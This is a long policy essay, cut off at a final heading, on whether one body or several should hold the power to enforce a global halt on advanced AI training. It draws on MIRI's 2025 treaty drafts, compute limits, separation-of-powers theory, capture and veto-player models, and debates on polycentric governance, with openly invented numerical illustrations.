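# One Authority or Several: Who Should Hold the Power to Enforce a Halt on Advanced AI

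## What a halt would require, and who could be given the power to enforce it

A halt on advanced AI is an enforced stop to any training or research that would make AI systems more capable than an agreed limit. Existing systems could mostly stay in use. People who propose a halt are usually worried about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they expect companies to build it before anyone knows how to control it. Whoever enforced the halt would have the power to shut down laboratories and data centres anywhere in the world, perhaps for decades, so it matters a good deal whether one body holds that power or several share it.

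Much of the detailed work on halts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts from how developers make AI systems. They don't write a system's behaviour by hand; automated training sets hundreds of billions of numbers inside it. No one can tell from those numbers what the system will pursue, or adjust them to give it a chosen goal. A system made that way and much smarter than its makers might permanently disempower humanity. The paper cites a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences in which 38% put at least a 10% chance on an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans. The survey only records opinion, but the argument holds if the chance is more than tiny, because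 nobody would get a second try. Developers who share the worry carry on because they expect a rival to build such a system anyway.

Some people who take the danger seriously do not want a halt. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants laws that slow development down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. The first is largely a concern about enforcement, because a halt enforced on every state would prevent any of them from building AI first. The other two would still apply even if enforcement were perfect.

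### Two routes to a halt

The first route is a treaty in which states agree to stop and to make everyone else stop, because a partial halt does not last. In rough estimates from 2025, Scher and colleagues say that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They estimate that if the two countries paused together without global enforcement, the next closest actor would catch up, probably in a couple of years. A treaty would also have to last a long time. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use "Halt" to mean a global moratorium on both developing and deploying frontier systems, and they think the research needed before it could safely end might take decades. Over decades, chips get cheaper, training methods improve and governments change, so the treaty would need a standing institution to deal with those changes.

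The other route is a "pivotal act", a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. One company or government uses a powerful AI system to stop all the others without their consent, for example by disabling their chips. Barnett and Scher examine a similar scenario, which they call "US National Project", in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then takes unilateral control of AI development worldwide. They rate its risk of misuse by malicious actors as low, but its risks of war, loss of control of the AI, and bad "lock-in" (such as a stable global authoritarian regime) as high.

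A pivotal act is a single event, but it does not avoid the question of who should hold the power to enforce a halt. Factories can replace chips, and engineers do not forget what they know, so whoever stopped everyone once must be ready to do it again. That power therefore stays with the AI system, the people who can give it orders, or some institution to which those people transfer it.

The treaty route has the same problem, as its advocates acknowledge. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think it carries less of that risk than the present course. Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, rate its risk as "low" for loss of control, misuse and war, but "mid" for bad lock-in. These ratings are only their own judgement.

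### Where things stood in late 2026

No institution holds the power to enforce a halt. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September, is also voluntary (MercoPress 2026, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*). That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, which is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress (Los Angeles Times 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Democrats take over both chambers in January, and Stanton expects that this could revive stalled legislation,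 though the White House may not support it (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The United States and China have only a dialogue, reported in September (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It is to cover the testing of models before release and a direct channel for warnings of serious incidents (The Straits Times 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). None of this limits training, and at the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city Trump said that his country opposed "any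 form of globalist regulation" of the technology (The Daily Jagran 2026, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*).

### Why most proposals start with chips

"Compute" refers to both the chips that AI developers use and the calculations those chips perform. The calculations are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers stored in a form similar to scientific notation. The total number of FLOP used to train a system is a rough measure of the size of the training run, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that much, so developers had already passed the proposed limit.

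Enforcing a limit on operations means looking for buildings that hold many chips. The common yardstick for hardware is Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If it manages half of that in practice, one chip would need over sixty years to reach 10^24 FLOP, sixteen chips would need about four years, and two thousand would need under twelve days. This helps explain why the same proposal also bans keeping more than sixteen H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

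Two thousand chips are harder to hide than software. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so two thousand would have cost some $60 million, and they draw megawatts of electricity. MIRI's *Summary* of the proposed agreement points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. An inspectorate that monitored those firms could count new chips as they left the factory. Chips sold before the halt would be harder to count because someone would have to find them first.

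The count of operations is a proxy for what people fear, and a fixed limit on it allows more capable systems over time, because better training methods get more capability from the same number of FLOP. For this reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research, where the evidence would have to come from sources such as interviews and whistleblowers. In November 2026 the developer OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities, with benchmarks based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity may well track capability better than FLOP does, but measuring it requires access to the model, so it would not help against a developer who keeps a model hidden.

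### Five functions and one warehouse

Suppose a halt has been in force for some years. Electricity records show a warehouse drawing about three megawatts, and the state where it stands has declared no data centre there. A former employee tells a foreign embassy that the building holds two thousand chips. What happens next depends on who holds each of five functions, which are easy to confuse because the word "enforcement" can refer to all of them.

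A halt requires someone to set limits on how many chips an owner may keep without declaring them and how large a training run may be, and to revise both limits as methods improve. Whoever does this can make a warehouse of undeclared chips legal by raising the chip limit.

Monitoring means checking whether people follow the rules. Scher and colleagues would combine chip sales records, power consumption, state intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another state's request. Monitors will often find evidence that falls short of proof. They might report that they found the chips but were kept out of one hall by guards, or that the operator wiped the machines the night before.

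Adjudication is deciding from that evidence whether someone broke a rule, and who did. The owner may say that the missing declaration was an oversight and that the chips only run existing models for customers, which the rules may allow in a declared facility. It may also be unclear whether the violator is a company or the state. Evidence that would satisfy an intelligence service might not satisfy a court, and the service may refuse to reveal how it obtained the evidence.

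Enforcement in the strict sense means making the violator stop, through sanctions, loss of hardware or force. If the run started on the day of the tip, it will pass the limit in under twelve days. The agreement in MIRI's *Summary* gives a state five days just to answer an inquiry. Sanctions take months to work, so an enforcer who wants to stop this run needs the local police to cut the power, or a way to cut it from outside.

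Finally, someone must decide when the halt ends. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The call does not specify who would judge whether that consensus exists. The halt's founders would have to decide in advance whether it continues or lapses if the judges cannot agree. They would also have to rule out lifting the halt for a single laboratory, since that would give the laboratory's owner a monopoly on advanced AI.

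### Three designs and three tests

In a *single authority*, one body monitors for violations, rules on them and enforces its rulings. The American ban bill would come close to this within one country. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, describes a new cabinet-level agency that would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The agency would also write the safety rules, and regulators would have full access to companies' systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). It would not hold every power, however, because violators could face up to twenty years in prison and American courts would have to try them.

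*Functional separation* gives monitoring, adjudication and enforcement to different bodies. Inspectors report on a site, a tribunal rules on the report, and the enforcing body can act only after that ruling, so the site keeps running if the tribunal never rules.

In *polycentric governance*, several bodies with overlapping tasks make decisions independently under shared rules, without having to wait for one another. The overlap distinguishes it from functional separation, which also involves several bodies. Two inspectorates might each examine the warehouse, and one group of states might cut off its supply of chips while another group was still arguing about the evidence.

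Three tests help to distinguish the ways a design can fail. *Capture* is control of a body by an interest it exists to restrain, or by one member for its own ends. The warehouse's owner might have friends in the inspectorate, or a powerful member state might use inspections to learn a rival's secrets. Capture does not require bribery. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, warned that Amodei's proposals for regulating models case by case could produce "a sort of safety-washing or regulatory capture". They argued that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. A regulator who cannot tell will presumably rely on the company's view. A halt based on counting chips is less vulnerable to this, though its rules on research would raise the same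 problem.

*Deadlock* is a failure to act because a participant withholds consent that the rules require. The state that hosts the warehouse may have a seat on the deciding body and vote no. If the run takes less than two weeks, delay can prevent a halt as effectively as a no vote.

*Accountability* is the ability of those affected to learn what a body did, challenge it, and get it corrected or the body's officers removed. If the enforcers destroyed the warehouse and it turned out to be a hospital group's computing centre, the hospital group would want to see the evidence and contest the decision. People elsewhere in the world would also have a claim if the monitors let a real violator go, but they might never hear of it. Secrecy makes both claims harder to press. MIRI's agreement would keep the details of tests on new models secret by default. This is a reasonable way to stop dangerous methods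 from spreading, but the hospital's lawyers could be refused on the same grounds if they asked what the inspectors thought they had found.

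## The theory of dividing power: what it prevents and what it costs

Most arguments for dividing the power to enforce a halt come from constitutional theory. Montesquieu gave the classic version in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He observed that anyone who holds power tends to abuse it until something stops him, and he thought good character was not enough to prevent this, because even virtue needs limits. His remedy was that "power should be a check to power".

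Montesquieu distinguished the powers to make laws, to carry out public decisions, and to judge crimes and disputes, and he gave a separate reason for keeping each pair apart. Someone who both makes and executes the laws can write tyrannical ones for his own use. A judge who also makes the laws has arbitrary control over people's lives, since he can decide what the law is as he goes along. A judge who also commands the executive's force might behave like an oppressor.

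Montesquieu's argument is a good one for separating adjudication from enforcement in a halt. It applies much less to separating monitoring from enforcement, because he did not count inspection as a power of its own. The nearest thing in his scheme is the legislature's right to examine how the executive has carried out its laws.

Montesquieu also thought power could be divided too far. He wrote that executive power belongs with one person because it always needs speed, and that the legislature should have no right to stop an executive act. He faulted the Roman tribunes, officials who could forbid the acts of other magistrates, for blocking execution as well as legislation. A rule that three bodies must consent before anyone cuts the electricity to a suspect warehouse is close to what he opposed.

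Montesquieu had little evidence. He used England as his model but declined to examine whether the English actually enjoyed the liberty he described. He contrasted it with the Italian republics, where one body of magistrates held all three powers. He thought they had less liberty than the monarchies, and they kept state inquisitors and a "lion's mouth" into which informers could drop written accusations at any hour. A halt that depends on whistleblowers needs a similar way to submit reports, so it matters whether the people who read the reports also pass sentence.

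In *Federalist 47, Federalist 48, and Federalist 51* (1788), Madison defended the proposed United States Constitution against critics who complained that it mixed the branches' powers. He agreed with them that putting all powers in the same hands, even elected hands, is "the very definition of tyranny". But he read Montesquieu as forbidding only the extreme case, in which whoever holds the whole of one power also holds the whole of another. He argued that some mixing was necessary because a branch with no hold over the others cannot defend itself. He called written limits on each branch's powers mere "parchment barriers" and said that in the American states that had relied on them, legislatures had taken over the other branches' powers.

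Madison instead wanted to give officials both the means and a personal motive to resist encroachment by the other branches. Each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing or paying members of the others, and an official's ambition should be tied to the powers of his office. He did not expect the branches to be equally strong, so he wanted to split the strongest and strengthen the weakest. In a halt, the strongest body would presumably be the one that can cut off the supply of chips or send soldiers. An inspectorate would have only its findings, so by Madison's reasoning it would need its own budget and a right to publish that the enforcers could not take away.

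### What it takes for one body to check another

Madison did not show that his arrangement would work, and Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, built a model to find out when it would. They treat a constitution as an incomplete contract because nobody can write down in advance what officials should do in every situation. Officials can therefore take "rents", meaning public resources they divert to themselves. Voters can dismiss them at the next election, and officials want to stay in office so that they can take more rents later.

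In a simplified version, one official controls a budget of 100 a year and values each year's money at 90% of the year before. He can take all 100 now and lose his job, or take a smaller amount *r* every year and stay in office. The steady income is worth *r* + 0.9*r* + 0.81*r* + ..., or 10*r*. Voters therefore have to let him take 10 a year, because with any less he would gain more by taking all 100 and leaving.

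If two officials have free access to the same budget, each can empty it, so voters have to buy off both, at about 9 each, and the loss nearly doubles to 18. The companion paper, *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996), calls this a "common pool" problem and warns that it can make separation harmful. Separation helps voters when the two bodies' interests conflict and neither can make policy without the other. If one body sets taxes and the other decides how to spend them, the first has no reason to raise money it cannot keep, and the second can steal only from an already small sum. This arrangement also helps voters get information from the two bodies.

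A halt could copy this by having one body set the total computing power the world may use and another decide who gets it. But the model also needs voters who can remove the officials, and a world inspectorate has no electorate. Its member states would have to fill that role, and the inspectorate would be inspecting some of them. The companion paper adds that in parliamentary systems the rules for appointing governments have to prevent collusion. Collusion would be a problem here too if the same few states appointed all the officials.

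Separating powers also has a drawback even when it works. *Comparative Politics and Public Finance* (1997), by the same economists, compares a presidential system, with a clear separation of powers, to a parliamentary one. The parliamentary system wastes more money but comes closer to providing enough public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. A halt is a public good. The comparison is about national budgets and applies to a halt only by analogy, but it suggests that clearly separated bodies might be honest and still enforce too little.

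Bribery differs from theft because it involves an outsider with something to hide. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) assumes that regulators are not benevolent and will suppress evidence if a firm pays them to. It shows that splitting tasks and sources of information among several regulators can protect against this.

Invented figures for the earlier warehouse example illustrate this. One piece of evidence comes from electricity records and another from chip sales. Hiding both saves the owner $10 million. If one reaches the tribunal, hiding the other still reduces the penalty by $2 million. A single inspector who holds both pieces can ask for a bribe of up to $10 million, so the treaty must offer a reward of about that size to keep the inspector honest. With two inspectors, neither knows what the other has found. An inspector who wants to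 be sure the owner will accept can therefore ask for only $2 million, and a reward of $2 million for each inspector is enough.

This depends on inspectors making cautious offers. Laffont and Martimort say that the result is robust to the firm's preferences and the order of moves "as long as one insists on safe side-contracting offers". An inspector willing to gamble might ask for $8 million, which is what hiding one piece is worth to the owner if the other inspector has found nothing. The protection also fails if inspectors can compare notes, because they are then in effect one inspector. To keep it, the designers of a halt would have to stop inspectorates from sharing evidence before they report, and the inspectorates would then miss violations that show up only when someone combines the two sets of records.

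*Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2011) gives the best objection to these models that I expect a treaty negotiator to raise.

"Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?" argues that checks on a president can make him cheaper to bribe. A president without checks takes what he wants, so a rich elite has little to offer him, while checks reduce what he can take for himself. The paper uses this to explain why majorities in Venezuela (72% in 1999), Ecuador (64% in 2008) and Bolivia (61% in 2009) voted for constitutions that strengthened their presidents. Survey data from 18 Latin American countries fit this explanation but show only a correlation. The same reasoning makes inspectors' pay important in enforcing a halt, because a company with a secret worth billions could cheaply bribe an inspector who has a modest salary and no other benefit from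 office.

### When one party controls every branch

Madison assumed that officials would identify with their own branch. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that political parties had overturned this assumption almost from the start. A member of Congress from the president's party usually gains more from the president's success than from defending Congress. They concluded that the branches check each other when different parties hold them, but that these checks largely disappear when one party holds them all, even though the constitution is the same.

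Gregory Elinson replied that the party account is incomplete too. Even when one party controls the legislature and the other holds the presidency, the legislature has not mounted a sustained defence of its powers, and he blames disagreements within parties. His cases include the impeachments of Bill Clinton and Donald Trump. If he is right, conflicting interests are not enough either, because a body also needs enough internal agreement to use its powers.

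States form blocs much as politicians form parties. If one great power and its allies chose the chief inspector, most of the judges and the commander of the enforcing body, the three bodies would be formally separate but serve the same interest. *Endogenous Presidentialism* (Robinson and Torvik, 2008) reaches a related result with a model in which presidential systems formally separate powers but do not necessarily have more checks than parliamentary ones, and presidents extract more rents. Levinson and Pildes discuss one remedy, which is to give the opposition party its own oversight powers. The equivalent in a halt would be to give a minority of states the right to demand an inspection.

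### Veto players and default rules

If the bodies really are independent, they may be unable to agree on anything. The main result of political scientist George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) is that policy becomes harder to change as veto players multiply and as their preferences move further apart. A veto player is a participant whose consent is necessary for a decision, such as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council.

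How far apart the bodies' preferences are matters more than how many bodies there are. For example, three bodies that must all agree to change a limit of sixteen chips can lower it if they prefer limits of four, ten and twelve, because all of them want fewer chips. If a body that prefers thirty replaced the one that prefers twelve, the three could no longer agree to move the limit in either direction. Adding a fourth body to the original three would create no new obstacle if it preferred a limit of eight, because its preference lies between theirs. For the same reason, it would seldom object to something the others all accepted, so it would add little protection against a biased decision.

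Whether this stability is good depends on what stays in place. If ending the halt requires everyone's consent, having many veto players makes the halt durable. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, finds a similar advantage in having two regulators, which reduces efficiency somewhat but makes a settled bargain harder to reopen. But if nobody can revise a limit on chips or training, the limit gets weaker every year.

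Much therefore depends on the default rule, meaning what happens when the deciding body does not reach a decision. If a suspect site keeps running until all three bodies agree to stop it, one captured body can protect a violator. If the site stays shut until all three agree to reopen it, one captured body can keep an innocent owner out of business indefinitely. The same choice arises for the halt as a whole. If it lapses unless everyone renews it, any one party with a veto can end it, and if it continues until everyone agrees to lift it, any one can prolong it after the danger has passed.

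Under a mixed rule, the inspectorate alone could order a short shutdown, say of fourteen days, but seizing the chips would require all three bodies to agree. The shutdown would interrupt the training run in the warehouse, which needs less than twelve days to pass the limit, and an innocent owner would lose two weeks. The rule would have to forbid the inspectorate from renewing its own order. Otherwise, it could extend the shutdown indefinitely. But Gratton and Morelli (2021) point out that checks may erode in a crisis, as during COVID-19, because voters demand swift action or governments use emergency powers.

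### Two kinds of error, with numbers

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz made the trade-off precise in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which models fallible reviewers screening investment projects. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if a lower reviewer and then a higher one approve it. In a "polyarchy", either reviewer can approve it alone. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than the polyarchy but rejects more good ones. Which is better depends on how many of the projects are good and how much each kind of mistake costs.

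Suppose that each body with power over enforcement has an independent 10% chance of capture, and that a captor will use the body either to attack an innocent party (abuse) or to protect a guilty one (blockage). A single authority then has a 10% chance of each. If three bodies must all agree, abuse requires the capture of all three, which has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, chance. Blockage requires the capture of only one, which has a 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, chance. If any one body may act alone, the chance of abuse is 27.1% and the chance of blockage is 0.1%.

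A majority vote protects better against both abuse of the power and attempts to block it. When five members perform one function and three votes decide, a captor needs three members to do either. The chance of capturing at least three is about 0.9%.

| Design | Abuse, independent capture | Blockage, independent capture | Abuse, with a 5% common cause | Blockage, with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
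| Single authority | 10% | 10% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Three bodies, all must agree | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.1% | 30.7% |
| Three bodies, any one may act | 27.1% | 0.1% | 30.7% | 5.1% |
| One function, three votes of five | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Three functions, each decided by three votes of five, all must agree | under 0.0001% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7.4% |

The majority vote cannot simply replace functional separation, because its five members all do the same job. A panel of five judges can outvote a corrupt member, but it cannot inspect the warehouse itself if the inspectorate refuses to. Combining the two, with a panel of five in charge of each function, reduces the chance of blockage from 27.1% to 2.5% and makes abuse very unlikely. This requires fifteen independent members, and it may be hard to find that many whom no great power controls.

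Without such panels, the choice between one body and three depends on how harmful each error is. Going from a single authority to three bodies that must agree lowers the chance of abuse by 9.9 percentage points and raises the chance of blockage by 17.1. When opportunities for each error are equally common, the change is worthwhile only if abuse is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as blockage. People who disagree about the right design for a halt often disagree about this ratio. Someone who thinks one missed training run could kill everyone will probably prefer the single authority, while someone who thinks the enforcer could become a permanent world dictatorship may not.

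The 10% figure is invented, and it has no time limit, which matters for a halt that might last decades. If it is the chance of capture in each decade, and captured bodies stay captured, then after fifty years each body has a 41% chance of being captured, and three bodies that must all agree have a 79% chance of being blocked. Even the panel of five has a 33% chance of each error. Majority voting protects against occasional corruption as long as someone notices it and replaces the corrupt members.

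### Common causes, and guards who rely on each other

The low figures for abuse also assume that each body's risk of capture is independent of the others'. In a *common-cause failure*, a single cause makes several nominally independent bodies fail together. That cause could be a dominant bloc of states, a shared budget, or one software company that supplies all three bodies. If there is a 5% chance that one power captures all three at once, the chance of abuse is 5% plus 0.1% of the remaining 95%, or about 5.1%. That is some fifty times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. A fourth or fifth body would hardly reduce this risk, so money would be better spent on making the existing bodies more independent. Abuse is still less likely under separate bodies than under a single authority, at 5.1% against 14.5%, but the advantage has shrunk from a hundredfold to less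 than threefold.

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar point about physical security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written when governments were adding guards at nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks. He described three ways extra guards can make a site less secure.

Adding guards can increase the risk of betrayal from within. If each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor and any one traitor can do the damage, ten guards raise the risk to 9.6%. In a halt, this applies most to inspectors who see dangerous training methods, since any one of them could leak them.

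Guards may also work less carefully because they expect others to catch what they miss. Suppose one inspectorate working alone finds 90% of violations. Two inspectorates that each found 90% would together find 99%. But if each relaxed and found only 65%, together they would find about 88%, less than the one working alone.

Finally, managers who feel safer may take greater risks. States that trusted a triple-checked halt might allow larger stocks of chips or let developers work closer to the limit. Redundancy can still be useful, but the table above uses a fixed chance of failure for each body, and Sagan argues that adding another body may raise that chance.

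### Polycentric governance

So far each design has had one inspectorate, one tribunal and one enforcer, or one body that does all three jobs. The theory of polycentric governance began instead with American cities that had dozens of overlapping municipalities and special districts. Reformers saw duplication and wanted to merge them. *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961), by Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, argued that many formally independent decision-making centres can work as a coherent system, and that a single government for the whole area may be too remote to notice what different neighbourhoods need.

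They required the centres to take one another into account when they compete, make contracts and cooperate, and to have some central mechanism, such as a court, for settling their conflicts. Each centre should also cover roughly the people its decisions affect, which is hard to arrange when a training run in one country could endanger every other country.

Elinor Ostrom extended the theory to climate change in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010). Cities, states and firms can start cutting emissions without waiting for a global treaty, and they can learn from each other's experiments. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, summarise the wider claim that polycentric arrangements may be more creative and more legitimate than centrally coordinated ones. Ostrom also acknowledged difficulties,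 including free riding and "leakage", in which polluting activity moves to places with weaker rules.

Leakage could defeat a halt entirely, whereas it only weakens climate policy. If nineteen of twenty equal emitters cut their emissions, the world gets about 95% of the benefit. If nineteen of twenty countries stop training advanced AI, the last one may still build the system the halt was meant to prevent, and it may attract the other countries' engineers. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the result depends on the worst performer. If each of twenty countries has an independent 98% chance of keeping the halt, the chance that all of them do is about 67%. Trying out different local rules is also less attractive when a single failure could end the halt.

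Monitoring is different, since only one monitor needs to catch a violation. Three independent inspectorates that each find 70% of violations would together find 97%, provided they do not relax in the way Sagan described. Overlapping monitors have helped police the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. So a halt could reasonably have many monitors and one set of limits. It is less clear whether enforcement should be divided. If several coalitions can each cut off a violator's chips, the violator will find it difficult to block them, but any one of them might also act wrongly on its own, as in the row of the table where any one body may act.

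### Centralised or fragmented AI governance

Cihon and colleagues asked whether the world should govern AI through one umbrella organisation or a patchwork of organisations. They drew on the history of trade, environmental and other treaties, and treated centralisation as a matter of degree. They were not considering a halt and did not specify what a central body would do, although they listed controlling computing hardware as one possibility.

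The main argument for a central body is its influence. The World Trade Organization became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Fragmented environmental treaties have sometimes worked against each other. The ozone treaty, for example, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, to replace the chemicals it was phasing out. A central body is also cheaper to deal with, and poorer states cannot afford to send experts to every forum. For a halt, conflicting rules would be a bigger problem than cost, because a laboratory could choose the definition of a training run that suited it.

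But such a body takes a long time to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the negotiations that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If an agreement on AI took that long, companies would do a lot of training before it applied. Cihon and colleagues add that progress tends to be hard when a few states have much larger stakes in a technology than the rest, as they do in AI.

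In their account, both centralised and fragmented systems are open to capture. A single institution gives lobbyists one target, and they cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 influenza pandemic. In a fragmented system, a powerful state or company can send representatives to every forum, while smaller parties cannot. They also say that a decentralised system fails only if all its parts fail at once. This is true when any one part can do the job, which is why blockage is so unlikely in that row of the table, but not under functional separation, where the failure of one part is enough to stop enforcement.

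They also describe a dilemma between breadth and depth, in which strict rules deter states from joining and wide membership tends to weaken the rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change left out most legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. One suggested solution is to begin with a "critical mass" of willing states. A halt could begin that way, but it could not stay limited to those states for long, because it has to be both strict and nearly universal.

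Fragmentation also allows forum shopping, in which a participant picks whichever institution suits it. Developed states moved negotiations on intellectual property from a UN trade body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. The United States has led most successful moves of this kind. Forum shopping can help when one forum has stalled, as when campaigners took the landmine ban to a new one. But if several tribunals could hear disputes about a halt, a state accused of hiding chips could take its case to the one most likely to rule in its favor.

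Cihon and colleagues concluded that the details of a central body matter more than whether there is one, and that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They suggested periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses to keep the body adaptable. Both would be awkward in a halt, since each renewal gives a veto player another chance to end it. The journal version of their paper, *Fragmentation and the Future*, applies the same trade-offs to high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers). It again recommends getting the design right and watching whether the existing institutions organise themselves.

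Five years later, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argued firmly for fragmentation in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, in response to calls from the UN Secretary-General and the founders of OpenAI for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They think that consolidation is premature and that no single body could keep up with AI. They instead want a "network of networks" modelled on the internet, where traffic takes another path if one connection fails. Governments, standards bodies and expert groups would work in parallel, and duplication would be useful because it creates natural experiments, in which some efforts succeed and others fail.

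Cihon and colleagues had already given reasons to doubt this. Trade agreements did eventually merge into the WTO without a central plan, but it took decades, with much forum shopping and inaction along the way. They also noted that a free market in institutions may not work well for AI, because a few suppliers control most computing power and expertise, and great powers have outsized influence over which forum prevails. The internet is also a mixed precedent. Kerry and colleagues concede that its networks spread harmful information and that engineers had to add security afterwards.

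A supporter of a halt could accept nearly everything Kerry and colleagues say about ordinary AI policy. Standards for hospital software or rules on bias can differ between countries for years without disaster, and the natural experiments this creates are worth having. A halt has one narrow aim and can withstand few failures. Although Kerry and colleagues generally prefer many centres, even they make an exception for military AI. They write that limits there depend on the United States and China, because no broader consensus is possible unless those two agree.

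## Two drafts of one treaty: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposals of 2025

MIRI published two versions of its proposed treaty in 2025. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, came out in September with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The second, the agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November, moved most of the power from a world agency to two governments.

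Both versions have fifteen articles on the same subjects in the same order. Much of the wording is identical, as are the main limits on training runs and undeclared chips. The September drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law, and Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. Gaps in the wording are therefore to be expected, and they matter less than the choice of who decides.

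The team already knew of a precedent for the change. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk from that August, described a still earlier draft built around one international agency. He mentioned that under the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, each side had instead checked the other directly, without a third body. The November draft is much closer to those treaties.

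| | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main institution | International Superintelligence Agency | A coalition of states with a Coalition Technical Body |
| Role of ordinary members | Conference of all parties, at least once a year, one vote each | Review conference every three years |
| Executive Council | Fifteen members, five of them permanent | The United States and China, with room for others |
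| Council's voting rule | Majority for most decisions | Consensus, and each member can veto the technical body |
| Setting the limits | Director-General proposes, council majority approves | Technical body decides, either council member can veto |
| Approving medium-sized training runs | The agency; 30 days of silence count as approval | American and Chinese inspectors, both in writing |
| Monitoring | The agency, with help from national intelligence | National governments, with the technical body coordinating |
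| Adjudication | Council majority | Council consensus |
| Enforcement by force | Individual states, with council review | Individual states, with council review |
| Amending the treaty | All parties, or no objection within 90 days if the council recommends it | Council consensus |

### One agency or two governments

Under the September draft, the conference of all parties sets policy, adopts the budget and elects ten council members for two-year terms. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other seats, but without the veto they have there. An inspection needs eight of the fifteen votes. The weak point is the quorum rule in Article III, which requires two thirds of the council to attend. Six members could block any decision by staying away, so a great power with five loyal allies on the council would have a veto in practice.

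Ordinary members have much less say in the November draft. The United States and China may invite selected states to debate but not to vote. Any party can recommend an amendment, but the council can ignore it. The United States and China may also add members to the council, though MIRI's later summary describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" those two countries. Scher and colleagues say the council emulates the Board of Governors that oversees nuclear inspections, although that board has thirty-five members.

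Funding follows the same pattern. All parties would fund the September agency on a scale derived from the UN's, while the two council members would pay the November technical body's regular budget and decide how to split the cost. They would also appoint its Director-General and could recall him. Madison wanted the weaker branch's pay and appointments to be outside the stronger branches' control, and the Director-General would have neither protection. He would at least answer to two members who distrust each other, which makes it harder for either to use him against the other.

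### Who performs each function

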